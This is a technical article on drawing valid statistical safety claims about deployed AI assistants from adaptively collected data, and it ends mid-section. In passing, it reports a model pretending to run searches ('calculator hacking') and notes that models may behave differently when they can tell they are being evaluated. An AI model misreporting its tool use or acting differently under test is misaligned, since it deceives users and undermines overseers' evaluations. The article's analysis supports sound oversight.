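# Valid statistical guarantees for safety claims built from adaptively collected deployment data

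## Safety claims, deployment data and the feedback between them

A developer can support a claim that an AI system is safe by counting its interactions with real users and how many of them caused harm. Standard statistical methods turn those two counts into an upper limit on the underlying rate of harm, but they rely on assumptions about how the interactions were collected. Deployed AI systems tend to break those assumptions, because the system's behaviour and the operator's reactions determine which interactions happen next, which of them anyone checks, and when the counting ends. Statisticians call data adaptively collected when earlier results influence what the evaluator observes, labels or deploys next, or when collection stops. Some methods have guarantees that remain valid under this feedback. They grew out of work by Wald, Robbins and others in the 1940s and 1950s but stayed a small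 specialty until about 2017, as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues recount in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022).

### Safety cases

Such a claim belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), long before anyone applied the idea to AI, and the practice later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cites a Ministry of Defence standard that calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case.

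*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives are the claims that must hold for the system to count as safe enough. The argument explains why the objectives hold, and the evidence backs the argument. The scope states the conditions under which the case applies, such as who has access and which safeguards are running. In the paper's worked sketch, the objective is that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. An objective must concern an outcome, so "we ran the best available tests" does not qualify. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

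A count of failures in deployment is only evidence in this sense, so the argument needs a step that leads from the count to the claim. A confidence statement can serve as that step, but only if its assumptions are stated in the scope and hold for the way the developer collected the data.

Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases amount to a justification at release, in which the developer reports that it looked for problems and found none. In older industries, engineers start the safety case early in design and revise it while the system operates, until it is decommissioned. If Feakins and colleagues are right, every serious safety case will come to include deployment data, since keeping a case current requires accounting for what the system does in use. AI developers do not yet meet this standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026,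 describes safety cases as "an aspirational north star".

### Why developers turn to deployment data

Before release, developers test a model mostly on prompts they wrote themselves or picked because they are hard. These tests become less informative as models improve. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant (the safety report that accompanies the model), OpenAI describes its older tests for disallowed content as relatively saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that the scores hardly separate a better model from a worse one.

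The suites also don't resemble real use closely. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had a separate instance of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts from the same model as evaluations or ordinary traffic. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every traditional suite as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. A model that can tell the two apart may behave differently when tested, so a clean score supports only a weak claim about its behaviour in use.

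To address this, Williams and colleagues took the openings of real conversations from an earlier deployment and had the new model write the next reply. The resulting forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates the company later measured in production. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulated rate was 1.7 per 100,000 turns, and the production rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to mismatches between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can reduce, but only production data revealed the calculator-hacking error.

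Suppose a developer runs a general-purpose assistant and wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that it gives a harmful answer in at most 1 of 1,000 interactions. A failure is an interaction that breaches the stated safety criterion, as judged by a stated labelling procedure; for this assistant, it is a harmful answer. The risk limit, written p0, is the highest failure rate the claim allows. Here p0 = 0.001, or 100 per 100,000. If each turn counts as one interaction, the production rate of calculator hacking is well below this limit, so 1 in 1,000 is not an especially strict standard for a single kind of misbehaviour.

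### What 95% confidence guarantees

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure that produced the interval. If many developers collected data in the same way and each computed an interval, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true failure rate. Once computed, an interval either contains the true rate or does not, and the guarantee gives no probability that it does. A safety claim needs only the upper end of the interval. For the assistant, "95% confidence" means that if the true rate is above the limit, at most 5% of repetitions of the procedure will result in a false certification, which is a mistaken declaration that the limit is met.

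In the ideal case, every interaction fails independently with the same probability p, and the developer decides in advance to label n interactions drawn at random. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − p)^n, which for p = 0.001 first drops below 5% at n = 2,995. A developer who labels 2,995 interactions and finds no failures can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is below 0.001, because an assistant with a failure rate of 0.001 or higher would produce that result less than 5% of the time. With 10,000 labelled interactions, the developer can make the same claim after finding up to four failures. An assistant with p = 0.001 would show four or fewer about 3% of the time, but five or fewer about 7% of the time, which is above the 5% threshold.

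This calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant, outcomes are independent, the sample size does not depend on the results, the cases to label are chosen at random, and the labels are correct. Random sampling from a finished log removes the need for the first two assumptions, because the log has a fixed share of failures. But the resulting claim applies only to that log, and developers usually want to make claims about a system that is still in use.

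The rule people break most casually is to fix the sample size in advance. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. A developer who watches a dashboard of failures and writes up the safety case after a week with few failures is also letting the results decide when to stop collecting data.

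### How a system shapes the data that will certify it

Machine learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for the wider phenomenon, in which a model's outputs change the world that later data describe. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) review 84 works on it in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. Their opening example is a bank whose model rates an applicant as risky. The bank then charges a higher interest rate, which helps cause the applicant to default. They distinguish such effects from changes that would have happened anyway, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients. A deployed assistant can affect its own record in at least six ways.

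- The operator patches the system or rolls it back after incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one full cycle: staff saw unwanted behaviour in an internal model, paused access, built tests from the failures, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access. The data from before and after the pause come from different systems, and the failures themselves determined when the change took place.
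- A router sends more traffic to versions that look good. GPT-5 launched with a router that, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company trained continuously on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct. Past results thus help to decide how much data each model will contribute.
- Reviewers label only flagged conversations, or conversations that they selected in some other way for being difficult. OpenAI built the newer tests in the GPT-5.5 Instant card around production cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. That is a sensible way to make a hard test, but the share of failures in such a set is no estimate of the share in ordinary traffic. Lenders have a similar gap in their records, which cover only the loans they approved.
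- Users change what they ask. Fybish and Susnjak give the case of a patient who learns that "high-risk" patients receive extra follow-up care, and who exaggerates symptoms in order to qualify. Someone who meets a refusal from the assistant and rewords the request until it works is adapting in the same manner, and each rewording enters the log as a further interaction.
- The system refuses hard cases or passes them on. In GPT-5 at launch, a fast model answered most questions and a slower reasoning model took the harder ones. The fast model's record is then mostly a record of easy questions. It cannot support a claim about how that model would handle the others, which starts to matter as soon as somebody changes the rule for passing them on.
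- The developer retrains the model on its own traffic. The coding company Cursor described training its Composer model on the sessions of real users, with a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) every five hours. At that pace, one week of data comes from more than thirty different models.

There is some direct evidence that failure rates change in practice. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour across several GPT-5-series deployments, and for the median category the rate varied more within a single deployment than it changed from one model to the next. They warn that updates to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and other adjustments confound the comparison. This makes the drift harder to explain, but the cause hardly matters for computing an ordinary interval, because either way the deployment had no single failure rate to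 estimate.

### A fair game

The solution is to analyze each interaction from the moment just before it happens, rather than treat the whole deployment as one experiment with a fixed rate. Everything recorded up to that moment, including earlier prompts, answers, labels, patches and routing decisions, is called the history, or a filtration in the mathematical literature. A quantity is predictable if the history determines it before anyone sees the current outcome. For example, a router's choice of the next version is predictable if it depends only on past results, but a reviewer's decision about whether to label an answer is not predictable if the reviewer makes it after reading the answer.

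The conditional risk p_t is the probability that interaction t is a failure given the history. It replaces the single rate p and may differ at every step. It may fall after a patch and rise when users discover a new trick. It also depends partly on which history the analyst uses, since the risk given that the last ten users were probing for weaknesses is probably higher than the risk given only the date. Ramdas and colleagues allow the analyst to use less than the full record, and they quote Alan Turing, who remarked around 1941 that an estimate from part of the evidence may be better when the whole is too difficult to use.

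A hypothetical gambler bets on the assistant's good behaviour, one interaction at a time, at odds that match the risk limit of 0.001. The gambler stakes 999 coins, wins 1 coin if the interaction is safe, and loses all 999 if it is a failure. When the conditional risk is exactly 0.001, the average gain is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 999 = 0, so the game is fair. The gambler's fortune is then a martingale, which means that its expected next value, given the history, equals its present value. When the conditional risk is 0.002, the gambler loses one coin per round on average. As long as the conditional risk never drops below the limit, the fortune is a supermartingale, which means that its expected next value, given the history, is no more than its present value. The gambler gains on average only when the conditional risk is below the limit. At 0.0005, for example, the average gain is half a coin per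 round.

If the bettor's fortune grows large, that is therefore evidence that the assistant is safer than the odds imply. Ramdas and colleagues base their whole theory on the idea that a bettor discredits a set of probabilities by making money at the odds they imply.

The gambler may use anything in the history to raise or lower the stake or sit out a round, so long as the stake is predictable and never exceeds the money in hand. No such scheme makes a fair game profitable on average. "Martingale" was originally the name of a scheme that seems to do so, in which the player doubles the bet after every loss until a win recovers everything. The scheme fails if the player runs out of money before winning. Choosing when to stop does not help either, because under any stopping rule the expected fortune at that point is no more than the starting fortune. Ville's inequality uses this fact to limit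 the chance that the fortune ever becomes large.

The game suits deployment data because the average gain in each round depends only on the conditional risk in that round. It therefore allows the risk to change from day to day, a router to choose the version based on its past results, and the developer to stop whenever the record looks good enough. The game does not handle outcomes that nobody labels, since bets on them cannot be settled, so choosing what to label needs a separate design.

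The developer of the assistant works in roughly the following order. The developer first examines how far an ordinary interval can mislead on data of this kind and decides what "at most 1 in 1,000" refers to: the interactions already in the log, those of the coming month, or each version separately. The developer then sets rules for recording, sampling and labelling. Once outcomes are labelled, the developer can test the risk limit using e-values, a measure of evidence that works like the gambler's winnings, and compute an upper bound that stays valid as data accumulate. The developer needs further corrections to compare versions that received unequal traffic and to use audits that deliberately search for failures. Before wording the claim in the safety case, the developer must also account for updates that change the model during the count and for harms too rare to assess with any feasible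 count.

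## How ordinary confidence intervals go wrong

Observing 2,995 interactions without a failure supports the safety claim about the assistant only if the results didn't influence which interactions the developer counted. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, distinguish three kinds of influence. (A multi-armed bandit is a procedure that repeatedly chooses among several options, here versions of the assistant, and learns from the results.) Under adaptive sampling, earlier results determine how much data is collected from each version; under adaptive stopping, when collection ends; and under adaptive choosing, which version the developer reports on. The resulting biases can go in opposite directions and partly cancel, so a reviewer who knows only that the data were adaptive can't tell whether the reported failure rate is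 too high or too low.

### Three sources of bias

An estimate is biased if its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure differs from the true value. For a version named in advance, Shin and colleagues prove that

bias of the sample mean = −Cov(sample mean, sample count) / expected sample count.

The covariance is positive if the version tends to receive more draws in the repetitions where its sample mean is high. The formula follows from writing the expected number of successes in two ways. It equals the true success rate times the expected number of draws, even when past results decide that number, for the same reason that no betting strategy makes a fair game profitable. It also equals the expectation of the sample mean times the number of draws, which is the product of their expectations plus their covariance. Equating the two expressions and rearranging gives the formula.

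For example, suppose a version gives a good answer with probability 1/2, and the operator tries it a second time only if the first answer was good. The record is 0 out of 1 half the time, 1 out of 2 a quarter of the time, and 2 out of 2 a quarter of the time. The expected sample mean is ½ × 0 + ¼ × ½ + ¼ × 1 = 0.375, which is 0.125 below the true value of 0.5. The formula gives the same bias, −0.125, because the expected count is 1.5 and the covariance between the count and the sample mean is 0.1875. The sample mean is too low on average because a second answer can lower it after a good start, but the operator never collects a second answer that could raise it after a bad one. An operator who drops versions after a bad start will therefore tend to underestimate them.

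Stopping rules can also bias the estimate upward. In an example from Shin and colleagues, the analyst alternates between two versions and stops as soon as the first version succeeds, so its sample is small exactly when its sample mean is high. If its true success rate is μ, its expected sample mean is μ ln(1/μ) / (1 − μ), which is about 0.69 for μ = 0.5. The same expression applies to an operator who withdraws an assistant at its first harmful answer, with μ as the failure rate. For μ = 0.001, the recorded failure rate averages 0.0069, about seven times the true rate. A developer who writes up the safety case after a quiet week creates the opposite bias, because stopping on good news makes the system look safer than it is.

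Suppose two versions, both with a true success rate of 0.5, each go through the two-draw rule, and the operator reports only the higher of the two sample means. Each version's mean still averages 0.375, but the reported mean averages 0.594 and the unreported mean averages 0.156. Adaptive sampling biases both estimates downward, but selecting the higher one raises the reported estimate above the true rate on average.

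### Whether the bias is on the safe side

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) contains what is probably the best-known result in this literature. It proves that sample means are too low on average under two conditions that most bandit algorithms satisfy. First, if the algorithm would pick an option when its mean is low, it would also pick it when its mean is higher, all else being equal. Second, when the algorithm passes over an option, that option's results do not affect which of the others it picks.

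In their smallest example, two options get one draw each, and a third draw goes to whichever did better, or to the first if they tie. The first option's bias is then −½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two success rates. If both versions of an assistant answer safely 999 times in 1,000, the first version's observed failure rate averages about 1.5 per 1,000 instead of 1. This suggests that a router that favours good versions makes every version look more dangerous than it is, which would put any error on the cautious side.

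The theorem is correct, but it concerns an option and a time that are both fixed in advance. A safety case usually concerns the version that won, and its developer often writes it when the record looks good. Shin and colleagues call the earlier paper "unfortunately misleading for practitioners" for this reason. They prove that the winner's sample mean is biased upward or unbiased under lil'UCB, a well-known algorithm for finding the best of several options, even though the algorithm samples promising options more often. They leave open whether the same holds for other algorithms of this kind. Nie and colleagues mention the "winner's curse", but as a separate problem of selective reporting. A developer who routes traffic by results and then certifies the winner has both problems.

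The direction of the bias also says little about how often an upper limit fails. Suppose a developer tests ten versions, all with failure rates just above 1 in 1,000, on a planned 2,995 interactions each. Every version has about a 5% chance of a clean run, so the chance that at least one has a clean run is about 40%. Each of the ten intervals is valid on its own. The developer who reports only the clean version, with its ordinary 95% limit, still makes a false certification 40% of the time. (Bandit allocation, which sends more traffic to the versions that have done better so far, can also spoil the bell-curve approximation behind many ordinary intervals.)

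### Looking until the limit is met

Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, describe a scientist who repeats an ordinary 5% test after every few subjects and stops the first time it rejects. The chance of a false rejection is at most 5% at any sample size fixed in advance, but this scientist's sample size depends on when the test rejects. In most typical settings, the chance of eventually rejecting a true hypothesis this way is 100%, which statisticians call "sampling to a foregone conclusion". For the assistant, the hypothesis under test is that the risk limit is not met, so rejection means certification. A system exactly at the limit is certain to pass eventually, and one slightly above it is nearly certain to pass.

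The reason is a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm. The ordinary test checks whether the gap between the observed and expected number of failures exceeds a fixed number of standard errors. At any one large sample size, the gap is more than 1.64 standard errors on the favourable side about 5% of the time. But the gap keeps fluctuating as data accumulate, and its largest swings, measured in standard errors, slowly grow, so it eventually passes any fixed threshold.

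An ordinary test repeated as data accumulate will eventually reject a true hypothesis, but this can take a very long time. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who thought the problem more theoretical than practical because reaching three standard errors could take billions of years of sampling. His point holds for strict thresholds, but at the usual 5% level false rejections come quickly. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) simulated survey experiments with no real effect and ran an ordinary test after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. About 35% of the simulations produced a false rejection at some point.

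The inflation is smaller for rare failures because there are fewer points at which the developer can first make the claim. Under the ordinary calculation, the assistant's developer can claim that the failure rate is below the limit after 2,995 interactions with no failures, about 4,740 with one, and so on up to about 9,150 with four. If the true failure rate is exactly at the limit, a developer who watches the count throughout and makes the claim as soon as the calculation allows it will succeed about 12% of the time within 10,000 interactions, compared with 3% for a single look at the end. That chance keeps rising if the developer keeps watching.

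Evaluators of language models are now building data-dependent stopping into their tools, mostly to save money. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents software from AISI that stops testing once the interval around a model's score is narrow enough. It uses Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior distribution over the unknown rate. Pilditch defends this with the principle that Bayesian conclusions depend only on the prior and the data, not on why the evaluator stopped. The principle holds for the probability the method computes, but it doesn't limit how often the procedure certifies an unsafe system, which is what the assistant's 95% refers to. Pilditch states explicitly that the tool guarantees the width of its intervals, not how often they contain the true rate. The target width in the experiments was 5 percentage points, fifty times the assistant's risk limit.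 Pilditch also warns about stopping before rare events have had a chance to appear, and makes the tool slower to stop when the measured rate is below 1%.

That warning applies even more strongly to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which proposes sampling each prompt until the estimated failure rate stabilises, typically after 20 to 50 samples. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, 50 samples will contain no failure 95% of the time. The estimate then stabilises at zero, even though the ordinary 95% upper limit is still nearly 6%.

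### Starting the count again

When a developer has promised a run without failures, the natural response to a failure is to patch the system and restart the count, on the grounds that the patched system is a new one. Suppose the patches do nothing, and each interaction still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of reaching 2,995 interactions without a failure, so the system fails 19 times on average before an attempt succeeds. Because failures occur about once per 1,000 interactions, the developer completes the promised run after about 19,000 interactions on average.

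A system twice as bad, failing once per 500 interactions, has a 0.25% chance of a clean run on each attempt. It would fail about 400 times, over about 200,000 interactions, before getting one. That is a lot of testing for a laboratory but not much traffic for a popular assistant with an automated grader. A single planned run would wrongly certify this system once in 400 tries, but a developer who keeps restarting after failures will always certify it eventually.

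*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes this problem in the testing of a nuclear reactor's shutdown software. The utility wanted to show, with 99% confidence, that the software failed on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,603 demands without a failure. Some people proposed that after any failure the engineers should fix the fault and run the same test again. Littlewood and Wright pointed out that this rule ignores the earlier failure, and that even a system whose faults nobody fixed would eventually pass. The rule had looked conservative because it also ignored the demands the software had handled correctly before the failure.

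Littlewood and Wright instead keep the whole record and raise the total number of demands required after each failure, from 4,602 with no failures (4,601 in their Bayesian calculation) to 6,635 with one and 8,402 with two. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the software must then complete 5,635 demands without failure, which is longer than the original test. If it comes on the last demand of that test, another 2,033 are enough. Repairing the fault does not reduce the required total. Littlewood and Wright defend this by citing evidence that some faults contribute orders of magnitude more to failures than others, so removing one may barely change the failure rate. They concede that a botched repair could make the software worse, and that their model ignores this.

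If the developer keeps the assistant's whole record and uses 95% confidence, the system that fails twice per 1,000 interactions has roughly a 0.3% chance of ever passing, whereas restarting made passing certain. Repeated looks are still a problem, because a developer who follows this rule is in effect watching the count throughout and has the same 12% chance of passing a system at the limit within 10,000 interactions. Restarting is easier to justify when a patch really does change the system, because the old failures then belong to a version no longer in use. But a long series of patched versions gives the developer many chances at a lucky run, so the developer has to divide the permitted 5% error among the versions.

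### Recognising the errors in a report

A reader can rarely detect these problems from the numbers in a report. Ramdas and Wang note that, for peeking, the reader needs to know the protocol by which the researcher collected the data. A run of exactly 2,995 clean interactions could come from a plan to collect the minimum, or from someone checking a dashboard every hour. A plan that states the sample size and is dated before the first interaction shows which of these happened. Without one, the reviewer should assume that the developer could have stopped at any time, and should ask for a method that accounts for this.

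Restarts are easier to spot because the count begins just after a patch or an incident, or the report gives a figure "since the last update". The reviewer should ask for all interactions and failures since testing began, along with the date of each change. For example, 19 failures in 16,000 interactions followed by 2,995 interactions without a failure is about what a system would produce if it failed on average once per 1,000 interactions and the patches had no effect.

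Adaptive sampling usually produces unequal counts. If one version has 80,000 interactions and another has 3,000, the reviewer needs to know what rule split the traffic and whether it used earlier results. If it did, the version with fewer interactions may well be safer than it appears from its record, and comparing the two plain averages will exaggerate the difference.

Adaptive choosing is the hardest to detect, because the evidence for it is what the developer left out of the report. A report on a single version should state how many versions the developer tested. It should also state how many time periods, categories of harm and graders the developer considered, if the developer could have picked different ones after seeing the results.

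## Choosing the quantity the claim is about

A developer who has disclosed every look at the data, every restart and every version tested must still say which failure rate the 95% refers to. Statisticians call the quantity a claim is about its estimand. If users sent the same mix of requests whatever the assistant did, each version would have a single failure rate, and the developer could estimate it from past use, future use or a test sample. Under feedback, the assistant's behavior changes what users request, so the failure rate differs between these settings. The assistant can then meet its limit of 1 in 1,000 under one definition of "failure rate" and exceed it under another.

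### An assistant that attracts harder requests

Suppose every request is either easy or hard, and the developer has built three versions of the assistant.

| Version | Failures per 1,000 easy requests | Failures per 1,000 hard requests | Share of hard requests it attracts | Failures per 1,000 on its own traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 4.0 | 10% | 0.76 |
| B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 50% | 1.10 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.8 | 60% | 1.20 |

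Version B fails half as often as version A on both kinds of request. But users notice it is more capable and send it more hard requests, so its overall failure rate is higher than A's and exceeds the limit. Of the 100,000 interactions logged so far, version A handled the first 60,000. Version B handled the next 20,000 while 10% of requests were still hard, and the last 20,000 after that share had risen to 50%.

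Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Anthropic (2026) found that the schooling needed to understand a user's prompts to its Claude models rose by almost a year for each year since the user signed up. But longer-term users may have been different from the start, and the data leave out everyone who stopped using Claude. The average prompt became slightly simpler between November 2025 and February 2026, while more casual users joined. A developer therefore has to measure whether traffic becomes harder over time rather than assume it does.

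### Five candidate failure rates

The average conditional risk over the interactions that took place is (p_1 + … + p_n)/n. In the example it is (60,000 × 0.76 + 20,000 × 0.38 + 20,000 × 1.10)/100,000, or about 0.75 per 1,000, which is within the limit. Labels for a random sample of the log are enough to estimate it, however users respond, because the number of failures minus the sum of the conditional risks behaves like the winnings in a fair game and becomes negligible relative to n as the log grows. This estimand suits decisions about the past, such as whether a deployment kept to the limit a customer had accepted. It can hide a recent deterioration, as in the example, where the risk in the last 20,000 interactions was above the limit.

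A developer choosing between versions needs a different quantity, the risk of one frozen version on a fixed population of requests. R(v, w) denotes the failure rate of version v on the traffic that version w attracts. B's failure rate on A's traffic is then R(B, A) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.38 per 1,000, half of A's rate on the same requests. The developer can estimate R(B, A) before release by running B on a sample of recorded requests.

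OpenAI's deployment simulation does roughly this. Williams and colleagues tested how much the choice of requests mattered by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its predecessor's traffic and from its own. Switching the traffic changed the rate of each kind of misbehaviour by at most a factor of about 2.5, a little less than the ratio between 0.38 and 1.10 in the example. Forecasts from older requests were worse, with an average error of a factor of 2.44 for public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. The simulation generates only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't capture how users react to that reply.

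The risk of version v on the traffic that its own deployment attracts is R(v, v), which *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls the performative risk. For version B it is 1.10 per 1,000. To estimate it, the developer has to deploy B and wait until users have adjusted, because the first 20,000 interactions would have given an estimate of 0.38. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model attracts the same data whenever someone deploys it, which rules out this delay. Performative risk is the right quantity for deciding whether a general release will stay within the limit. It doesn't show that the developer should go back to version A, which would fail on 2.2 per 1,000 if the hard requests kept coming.

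Developers also retrain their systems on the traffic those systems attract. Suppose that after each deployment the developer picks whichever version fails least on the latest traffic. That version is B on A's traffic, C on B's traffic (1.05 per 1,000 against 1.10 for B), and C again on C's traffic. Further retraining keeps C, so C is what Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable, meaning that R(C, C) ≤ R(v, C) for every version v. Each switch reduced failures on the existing traffic, but the failure rate users experienced after adjusting rose from 0.76 to 1.10 and then to 1.20 per 1,000.

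Stability therefore does not make a model safe. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that the only stable model can even be the one with the highest performative risk. Estimating the risk at a stable point requires several rounds of deployment and retraining, and the assumption that the process converges. The estimate helps a developer decide whether to let an automatic retraining process keep running.

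The last candidate is the risk in future use, the average of p_{n+1} to p_{n+m} over the next m interactions. This is what most people want to know when they decide whether a system should stay in service. If the developer kept version B and the share of hard requests rose to 60%, this risk would be 1.28 per 1,000. Past data can't determine it without an assumption about how the future resembles the past, and the argument in the safety case has to supply that assumption.

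### Confidence regions when a model changes its own data

A confidence statement about a stable point has to account for how errors carry over from one round to the next. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) show how to do this in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*. They extend a paper with the same main title by Li, Li and colleagues (2025), who derived the first confidence regions for repeated retraining but tested them only on a simulated two-parameter regression.

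In each round, the developer deploys a model, collects n fresh labelled observations from the traffic it attracts, and fits the next model to them. With unlimited data the models would follow a fixed path towards the stable point. With finite data each model misses the path slightly, partly because of sampling error in the current round and partly because the previous model, itself slightly off, attracted slightly different data. For a model with one parameter, the variance of the miss follows

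V_{t+1} = g²V_t + s²,

where s² is the new sampling variance and g is the fraction of a small error in one model that carries over to the next. A conventional interval uses only s². If no formula gives the response of the data to the model, Gao and colleagues estimate it by deploying slightly altered copies of the model, one for each parameter, and comparing the data they attract.

The experiments cover three settings. The first is a simulated loan market, tested with two strengths of feedback, in which a lender's interest rates drive away low-risk borrowers. The second is a simulation built on education data, in which students with poor predicted results are more likely to receive support. The third is a language model system that trains on its own output. A frozen model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers mathematics and commonsense questions in a fast or a slow mode, and a router with five parameters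 sets the probability of each. The system generates five answers per question, notes which mode produced the best one, and trains the router to predict that mode. Since the router influences which modes appear among the five answers, it also influences its own training labels.

The table shows how often nominal 95% regions contained the stable point in 10,000 repetitions of each experiment.

| Setting | Conventional region after one round | Repeated retraining, current round's variance only | Repeated retraining, corrected variance |
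|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, mild feedback | 81.98% | 95.23% | 95.24% |
| Lending, strong feedback | 4.43% | 92.11% | 96.60% |
| Student support | 80.35% | 96.42% | 96.58% |
| Language model routing | 84.86% | 98.60% | 98.61% |

The figures in the first column come from regions that were perfectly good for another estimand. Each contained its own target, the model that unlimited data from the first deployment would have produced, about 95% of the time. Most of the shortfall disappeared once the analysis followed the retraining towards the stable point. (Some of the later figures exceed 95% because Gao and colleagues widen the regions to allow for the distance still to go.)

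The variance correction mattered only under strong feedback, where g was about 0.57. The formula gives a long-run variance of s²/(1 − 0.57²), or about 1.5s², so a conventional interval is too narrow and should contain its target about 89% of the time. Gao and colleagues measured 88.77% for the current round's target. In the routing experiment, the equivalent of g was about 0.07, so the correction changes the width of the region by less than 1%.

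### How far these results reach for language models

The guarantees are approximate, become more accurate as n grows, and require the conditions under which Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining converges. The training loss must be smooth, meaning that its slope changes at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data. It must also be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least γ everywhere and so has a single lowest point. Finally, moving the model's parameters by one unit must shift the distribution of the data by at most ε. If εβ < γ, each round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together, and both converge to the same stable point. If one of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Gao and colleagues also require the probability of each observation to change smoothly with the parameters.

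The loss of a large language model is not convex in its weights, and nobody could deploy a separate altered copy for each of its billions of weights. Thresholds are also a problem because outcomes can jump at them. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin schools, where students' chances of graduating jump at the cut-off below which they receive help. A filter that blocks every answer above some risk score could produce a similar jump in an assistant's data.

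The theory better fits a small adjustable part attached to a frozen model, such as the router. Even the routing experiment does not closely resemble a deployed assistant, because its questions stayed the same throughout. It included feedback from the system's selection of its own training data but none from users. The regions also describe the router's parameters, not a failure rate. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) is closer to what a safety claim needs because it presents a way to recalibrate a model in steps while controlling its risk as deployment shifts the data, though its experiments concern credit default.

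Farina and Perdomo make no assumption about how people respond. In their method, the developer serves a random mixture of all the versions trained so far. The training algorithm must have low regret, which means that its total loss stays close to that of the best single model in hindsight. A martingale argument shows that the mixture is then stable, meaning that no single model would have done better by more than a small margin on the traffic the mixture attracted. This holds even when the traffic depends on every version deployed before. However, the specific algorithms they analyse have low regret for convex losses, and a stable mixture can still fail far more often than 1 in 1,000.

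A claim about the average conditional risk requires neither a stable point nor a model of how users react, so it is the best main estimand for the assistant. The developer can separately report the risk on a fixed population to compare versions.

### What the claim must fix in advance

The first choice is the unit in which failures are counted, because it can determine whether a system meets the limit. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, but only 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A limit of 0.1% would be met per message but exceeded per weekly user, although these signs are not themselves model failures. If each answer independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, about 1% of ten-answer conversations contain a harmful answer, and a user who receives 200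 answers a month has an 18% chance of seeing at least one. If the same number of failures cluster in a few conversations, fewer users see any, but those users see several. For an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls to finish a job, the whole task is usually a more sensible unit than a single answer.

The period and the versions matter just as much. In the example log, version B's average is 0.74 per 1,000 over its whole deployment and 1.10 over the second half. A developer who chooses between these after seeing the results can pick the one that satisfies the claim. The claim should therefore state its start and end dates, or the rule that will end the count. It should also say whether the limit applies to each version or to the mixture that users received, and which changes to the system prompt or the safeguards create a new version.

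The population in the claim has to match the data the developer can examine. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business and API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. Rates from such a sample support claims only about the remaining traffic. If a filter withholds some answers, the developer must also state whether the claim covers everything the model writes or only the answers users receive.

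Finally, the claim has to define what counts as a failure and who or what decides. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, and the company warned that its estimates could change materially as it refined its definitions. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, a modest change in the grading instructions could move the measured rate by more than the margin the developer is trying to prove. If the definition has to change during the count, the developer should also apply the new one to the earlier interactions, or the total will mix two quantities.

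## Recording, sampling and labelling deployment data

Once a claim states what counts as a failure and which interactions it covers, reviewers audit a sample of those interactions, because a popular assistant has too many conversations to read them all. The developer then estimates the total number of failures from the sample. A sound estimate requires a complete log, and the developer must set and record each interaction's chance of being audited before anyone knows whether it contains a failure. That chance must be above zero, and a very small chance can make the estimate imprecise. The developer must also measure how often reviewers are wrong.

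### What the log must hold

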